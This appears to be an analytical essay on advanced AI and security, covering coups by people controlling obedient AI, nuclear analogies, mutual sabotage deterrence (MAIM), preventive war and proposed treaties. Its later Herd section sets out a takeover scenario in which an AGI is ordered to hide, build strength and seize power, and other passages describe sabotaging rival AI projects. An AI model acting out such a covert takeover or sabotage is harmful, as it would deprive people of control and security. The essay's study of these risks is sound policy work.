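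Davidson thinks the plotters could seize power if 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a problem of coordination. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that they have already won and hope nobody contradicts them.

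Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to carry out illegal orders, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 12% (0.9<sup>20</sup>). If obedient AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the other five all obey is 59%. Real commanders' decisions are not independent because, as Singh emphasises, they watch each other. One public refusal can encourage others, and AI that never refused would replace most of the people who might refuse first.

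The cooperation of ordinary citizens also matters after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society would not cooperate. If AI could run the economy, a later regime might not need that cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator could use an army and police force of completely loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings.

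### How strong is the case?

The claim about exclusive access is the weakest part, at least for now. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so if a company tried to keep its best AI to itself, others would soon have something similar. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos already fit the pattern, but selected defenders also had access to that model, and an open model matched its hacking skill within months. Although copying makes terrorists more dangerous, it also makes a monopoly harder to keep. A monopoly could become easier to keep if AI began to improve itself quickly and one developer pulled far ahead.

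Competition between developers protects much less against a president who already commands the armed forces. Robots and drones cannot be downloaded, and in most countries the government is their only large buyer. The argument is therefore more serious when it is about loyal military AI, but that version depends on machines that can replace soldiers on the streets, which no army has yet.

Some readers of *AI-enabled coups* proposed giving AI values of its own, so that it would refuse to help with a coup as it now refuses to help with a bomb. This might work, but such an AI would no longer be obedient in the sense of doing whatever its controllers intend. Another reader objected that people might be unable to correct an AI whose values turned out to be wrong. A compromise would be an obedient AI that accepted important orders only when several people gave them together, such as a president,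 a judge and a leader of the legislature. Plotters would then have to win over a few officials, which is harder than acting alone but much easier than winning over an army.

Leaders can also misuse safeguards in a political struggle. One reader imagined leaders installing allies to supervise AI companies, supposedly to prevent a coup, or speeding up the race with China for fear that someone else would seize power first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argue that some would be hard for one person to remove. They add that most leaders have reason to support safeguards, since nobody knows in advance who would win a power struggle.

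Obedient AI would not take over on its own account, so a coup by its controllers becomes one of the main ways humanity could lose its freedom. This also removes a further objection to efforts to prevent coups. Several readers worried that such efforts could increase the risk of AI itself taking over, which some considered worse.

There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* puts it at about 10% over the next 30 years, or 0.35% a year, slightly above the nuclear experts' 0.25% a year for a war that kills more than 10 million people. The comparison means little, because the nuclear figure is the median of 110 answers about a danger that people have studied for decades, while the other is a rough judgement about technology that does not exist.

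### Presidents, company heads and democracy

The American president can order a nuclear launch from anywhere, without the agreement of Congress or the cabinet. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons compares this authority with that of the heads of AI companies. She thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons are often misleading in AI policy, but she finds this one useful because a chief executive can also decide alone to release something that may eventually harm millions of people.

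A nuclear launch could kill millions within half an hour, whereas a released model does harm only when its users misuse it, possibly much later. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a missile. The president, having won an election, has a stronger claim than a company to make such a decision.

Many Americans would like to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. Gibbons cites polls in which most are uncomfortable with that authority, and a bill in Congress that would restrict first use. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Amodei has proposed, with Lifland's support, letting the government block AI companies from releasing models, or even training them, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This would reduce the power of company heads but give the government more control over the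 technology that a president would need for an executive coup.

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons already undermine democracy. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Before 1945, a large war also needed millions of citizens to fight it, and they could refuse. A president can start a nuclear war without the consent of Congress or those citizens, so Scarry considers nuclear weapons incompatible with government by consent.

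Her argument is persuasive about the decision to start a nuclear war but weaker as an account of American government in general. Congress has not formally declared even a conventional war since 1942, so nuclear weapons cannot be the only reason for Congress's decline. Nuclear weapons also have not helped presidents stay in office. Richard Nixon could have ordered the destruction of the Soviet Union on the morning he resigned in August 1974, but that power was useless against Congress, the courts and the voters.

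Scarry and Davidson both worry about power that no longer needs many people's cooperation. Nuclear weapons removed that need from one kind of war, and obedient AI could remove it from conventional war, policing and administration, which a ruler needs to stay in power.

Even the control of nuclear weapons has depended on people who might disobey. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, later said that in the last weeks of Nixon's presidency he had told military commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. His legal authority to do this was doubtful, and the instruction would have worked only if the commanders were willing to delay an order from the president. An obedient AI under the president's sole control would have carried out the order without checking with Schlesinger.

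## Would deterrence restrain states armed with obedient AI?

Nuclear states that acquire obedient AI will probably still be afraid to invade each other, because each could still destroy the other's cities. Deterrence will do much less to prevent hacking and sabotage, where attackers can hide. It could also fail if a government believed, rightly or wrongly, that a rival's AI was about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

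### The conditions that made deterrence work

Nuclear deterrence relied on four conditions, none of which held perfectly. Governments could see roughly what forces their rivals had, knew what the weapons would do, could tell who had attacked them, and could retaliate after a surprise attack.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible forces | Satellites can count silos and bombers | Satellites can see data centres, but not what the models inside can do |
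| Known effects | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and more than 2,000 tests | No war yet between states with very advanced AI |
| A clear culprit | Radars and satellites can track a missile from its launch site | Sabotage can look like an ordinary fault |
| Secure second strike | Submarines and mobile launchers | A state may lose its data centres, but it still has its nuclear weapons |

The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples from it. Some senior officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. The essay argues that governments will have no comparable way to detect a rival's first deployment of superintelligence, and that everyone may take some time to recognise it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already surprised Washington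 in January 2025 with a strong model that was cheap to develop.

Releasing open-weight models gives criminals access to strong AI, but it also helps governments track their rivals' progress, since anyone can test the models, though it reveals nothing about models that companies keep private.

Uncertainty about what AI can do in war might make leaders cautious or make them assume the worst. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that commanders who fear hacking can't be sure whether a fault in their systems is an accident or an enemy attack. If both sides have this problem, he suggests, the uncertainty should make both less willing to start a complicated operation.

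### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states will threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

1. A state starts an AI project that could give it lasting dominance. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. The example they give is 10,000 copies of an AI that each work 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.
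2. Rivals have two reasons to be afraid. If the state keeps control of its AI, it could develop weapons they cannot resist. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals therefore threaten to disable the project. They can start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.
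4. The state cannot easily protect its project. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it.
5. Each government expects rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, so none of them makes one.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in this standoff but need to maintain it. They propose that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, by analogy with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Governments would also build data centres far from cities and accept inspections so that nobody bombs a site that only runs a consumer chatbot. The standoff is meant to last until states can verify each other's projects by other means.

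Obedience would weaken this arrangement by removing the second fear in step 2. Suppose a government values a superintelligence under its control at 100 and the loss of control at −1,000. With a 10% chance of losing control, the project is worth −10 on average, so the government might hold back even without foreign threats. If the AI is certain to obey, the project is worth 100, and only rivals' threats would deter the government. Its allies would also have less reason to object.

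### Would sabotage be enough?

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. The incentive to try grows with the value of success. If success is worth 100 times what the project costs, and a sabotaged state loses nothing beyond the project, going ahead is a good bet unless sabotage works more than 99% of the time.

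MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay presenting its author's views and not those of the whole institute, gives reasons to think sabotage would fall far short of that. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* also reports that in the war games its author has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. To deter a state, a threat might have to include attacks on other targets, which would make a wider war more likely.

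Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a project. The rival has to spend money on protection, and if it continues anyway, everyone else learns how determined it is. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue if it expected such a response. The first part of this reply is reasonable, but it supports using sabotage to slow a race. The original claim was that states would not start their projects because they would expect them to fail.

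Critics also object that nobody can say exactly what would trigger an attack. AI is taking over AI research gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify a response. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. That is weak evidence that the hints worked, since a foreign government would have little reason to black out the United States in peacetime.

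A mistaken attack may be the greatest danger. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to monitor, but progress may come from a better algorithm that satellites can't detect. Arnold also fears that each side will want to strike first because it expects the other to.

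As with missile warnings, most alarms would be false if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are such bids, and a spy agency correctly identifies 90% of them and wrongly suspects 10% of the others. It would flag 18 real bids and 98 harmless projects. If a state attacked every flagged project, about five out of six attacks would hit a harmless one.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself, since governments would spy on and sabotage each other even without a named doctrine. They may be right, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as self-defence could also make it easier for a leader to order an attack on poor evidence. Inspections would reduce mistakes, but the MIRI essay points out that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to carry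 out the threat.

Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney argue that a state that cannot identify its attacker cannot retaliate reliably, as nuclear deterrence requires. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this irrelevant because under MAIM the sabotage itself is the deterrent, whoever carries it out. That is true of the project under attack, but it does not address what happens next, when an angry government has to decide whom to blame.

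Some strategists would rather make states less afraid of losing the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against whatever an enemy's AI makes possible. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack in order to prevent it. Making the industry harder to disrupt conflicts with MAIM, which requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

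### Why might a state attack before it falls behind?

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a peaceful deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's theory of war explains why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may hide how strong they are, or quarrel over something they cannot divide. One side may also be unable to make a promise that the other can trust, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies this theory to a period of very fast AI progress and predicts that such progress would make commitment problems worse.

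Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10.

1. Today each has a 50% chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth 40 to each (50 − 10). Both would prefer an even split.
2. AI will soon raise one state's chance of winning to 90%. Fighting will then be worth 80 to it, so it will demand at least 80 and leave its rival no more than 20.
3. The rival can get 40 by fighting now, so it attacks.
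4. Both do worse than they needed to. The rising state would have been better off with a permanent even split, but nothing would have made it keep that promise once it was stronger.

In this model, the declining state attacks if the shift in the odds, in percentage points, is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the shift is 40 and the combined losses are 20, so it attacks. If each side would lose 60 in a nuclear war, the combined losses are 120, and no shift can be larger than 100. Secure nuclear forces therefore make a preventive war irrational even for a state that expects to fall far behind. They are less effective at deterring sabotage, because a state loses so little by hacking a data centre.

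States normally keep their promises to each other because they will deal with each other again and can punish a breach. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that a state with a large enough lead could break its promises without being punished. The essay recommends that states agree early about how to share both the power and the wealth that come from AI, since governments may not settle for money alone. It also suggests that states might one day trust an AI to judge and enforce their agreements, though it considers this a long way off.

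The United States faced a similar choice in the 1940s, when its nuclear monopoly was about to end. Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before that happened. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was usually a pacifist, did too. In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country. The Soviet Union had reason to fear American domination before 1949, but it could not destroy the American bomb plants, so it built its own bomb.

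The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an American attack in 1949 would have meant bombing dozens of cities, whereas a government today could try to stop a rival's AI project without killing anyone. But the states most likely to fear each other's AI already have nuclear weapons. Governments did carry out preventive attacks on Iraq's reactor in 1981 and Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States and China therefore seem more likely to hack each other's data centres than to bomb them.

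### Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable?

Deterrence depends on whether nuclear retaliation remains certain, and Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways that AI might undermine that certainty. Better analysis of sensor data could reveal submarines or road-mobile missile launchers. AI might also design an effective missile defence or help an attacker confuse enemy commanders. The Modern War Institute essay describes how sensors might detect submarines from tiny changes in water temperature or from their faint wakes.

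Fearon thinks second-strike forces would survive. An attacker would need either to destroy nearly every enemy weapon at once or to stop nearly every weapon the enemy launched. Suppose it must hit 110 submarines and launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it destroys them all only 33% of the time (0.99<sup>110</sup>). Even at 99.9% each, at least one survives about 10% of the time, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

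The defender can also make the attacker's task harder, even without advanced AI of its own.

- **Submarines.** Decoys could imitate them. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, beyond the reach of an enemy's submarine hunters.
- **Missile defence.** Missiles that change course unpredictably are very hard to intercept. A state could also send bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the enemy's country in advance.
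- **Command systems.** A state can cut them off from outside networks and use printed code tables for its messages. Hackers who got through would probably disable them only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

The Modern War Institute essay agrees that AI could help hide weapons as much as find them, for example by running underwater drones that sound like missile submarines. It predicts that any decisive lead would be short and hard to recognise at the time.

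This is a strong case against a planned first strike, but some of the remedies are dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city is much easier to steal than one at a guarded base, so states that hid bombs abroad to preserve deterrence against AI would make theft more likely. Fearon acknowledges that restoring a threatened deterrent could be costly and risky.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may also matter more than what it can do. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that a state might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon considers this most likely in a severe crisis, when each side already suspects that the other is about to attack.

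Nuclear weapons also protect a state from invasion better than they protect territory it does not consider vital. Fearon cites North Korea, whose small arsenal keeps it safe from invasion by far richer countries, and argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would not change that. But he accepts that better targeting could help a state take territory its enemy does not consider vital. China, for example, might use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers have to cross open ground. If he is wrong, AI would make a war over Taiwan more likely, and nuclear experts see such a war as a large part of the risk of catastrophe.

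Fearon himself worries more about terrorists and lone individuals with AI-designed germs than about war between great powers.

### What if many people control obedient AI?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues that AI could still lead to disaster even if people learn to make it obey. His argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and has four steps.

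1. The first AGIs will follow orders, because that is easier to achieve than good values and suits the people in charge.
2. Those people will probably not stop others from building AGI. Doing so would take hacking and constant surveillance, and could start a nuclear war.
3. More and more people will therefore control AGIs that can improve themselves.
4. Eventually one of them will order an AGI to hide, build up its strength and take over. Whoever attacks first will probably win, so everyone has a reason not to wait.

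Herd compares this with the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far, but with only nine nuclear states. As with terrorist groups, the number of holders matters even if nearly all of them are deterred. If each holder has a 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.9% with nine holders and about 63% with 1,000.

Readers of the post disputed several of these steps. One thought steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, because if the first attacker can defeat everyone, the first state to build AGI should be able to stop the others. The reply was that such an attack could succeed and still be so bloody that a government would put it off until someone worse acted.

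Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biology. A third argued that more participants make deterrence stronger, because an aggressor has to fear all the others together. That would work against an open invasion, but Herd's attacker stays hidden until it is too strong to punish. The most hopeful reply was that every holder would have superhuman advice. An obedient AI should warn its owner if an order would lead to ruin, and might find a cooperative solution that people had missed. But the owner could ignore the advice, and it would not prevent an attack if attacking was the best strategy.

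The number of actors with obedient AI would depend mainly on how much computing power it requires, since models are easy to copy. Herd's scenario becomes much more dangerous if a small group can expand in secret, which he thinks robots and hidden factories would make possible. After the discussion, he concluded that a handful of governments with such AI might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first governments to have it will agree on a worldwide halt, enforce it and share the benefits.

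### Arms control in 2026

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty to stop the race before anyone reaches superintelligence. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries could join. The treaty would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the treaty would mainly control AI chips.

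Verification would rely on limits to how fast a chip can calculate. In the RAND volume, Miles Brundage describes a system in which inspectors learn where the advanced chips are and what most of them are doing. The rest is "dark compute". Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. If a banned model takes 100,000 chips 90 days to train, the 50,000 unaccounted chips could train it in 180 days. If better methods halve the required computation each year, the same 50,000 chips could train it in 90 days a year later. The inspectors would therefore have to keep reducing the number of chips they cannot account for. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work if governments adopted it now, but admit that technical progress could weaken it and that the political will does not exist.

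Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, propose a more modest "AI cartel". Leading states and companies would give military AI features, such as special hardware or digital watermarks, that let outsiders tell it from civilian AI. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. These features could make inspections less intrusive, but they would not reveal a state that secretly ran a war plan on an unmarked civilian model.

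The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, opposes any arms control for AI. NIPP (2026) argues that China wants a treaty because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American companies would obey the law. It also argues that AI should not be counted and capped like a class of weapons. The worry about cheating is a good reason to insist on verification, but if each side refuses to negotiate until it trusts the other, neither will find out whether verification can work. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes starting with a smaller step, exchanging technical advice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI.

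Governments have so far chosen something close to this. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

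*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A government whose data centre suddenly failed could use it to ask whether the other was responsible. The other government would say no whether or not it was guilty, so the channel would calm a crisis only if the denial came with evidence that the first government could check.
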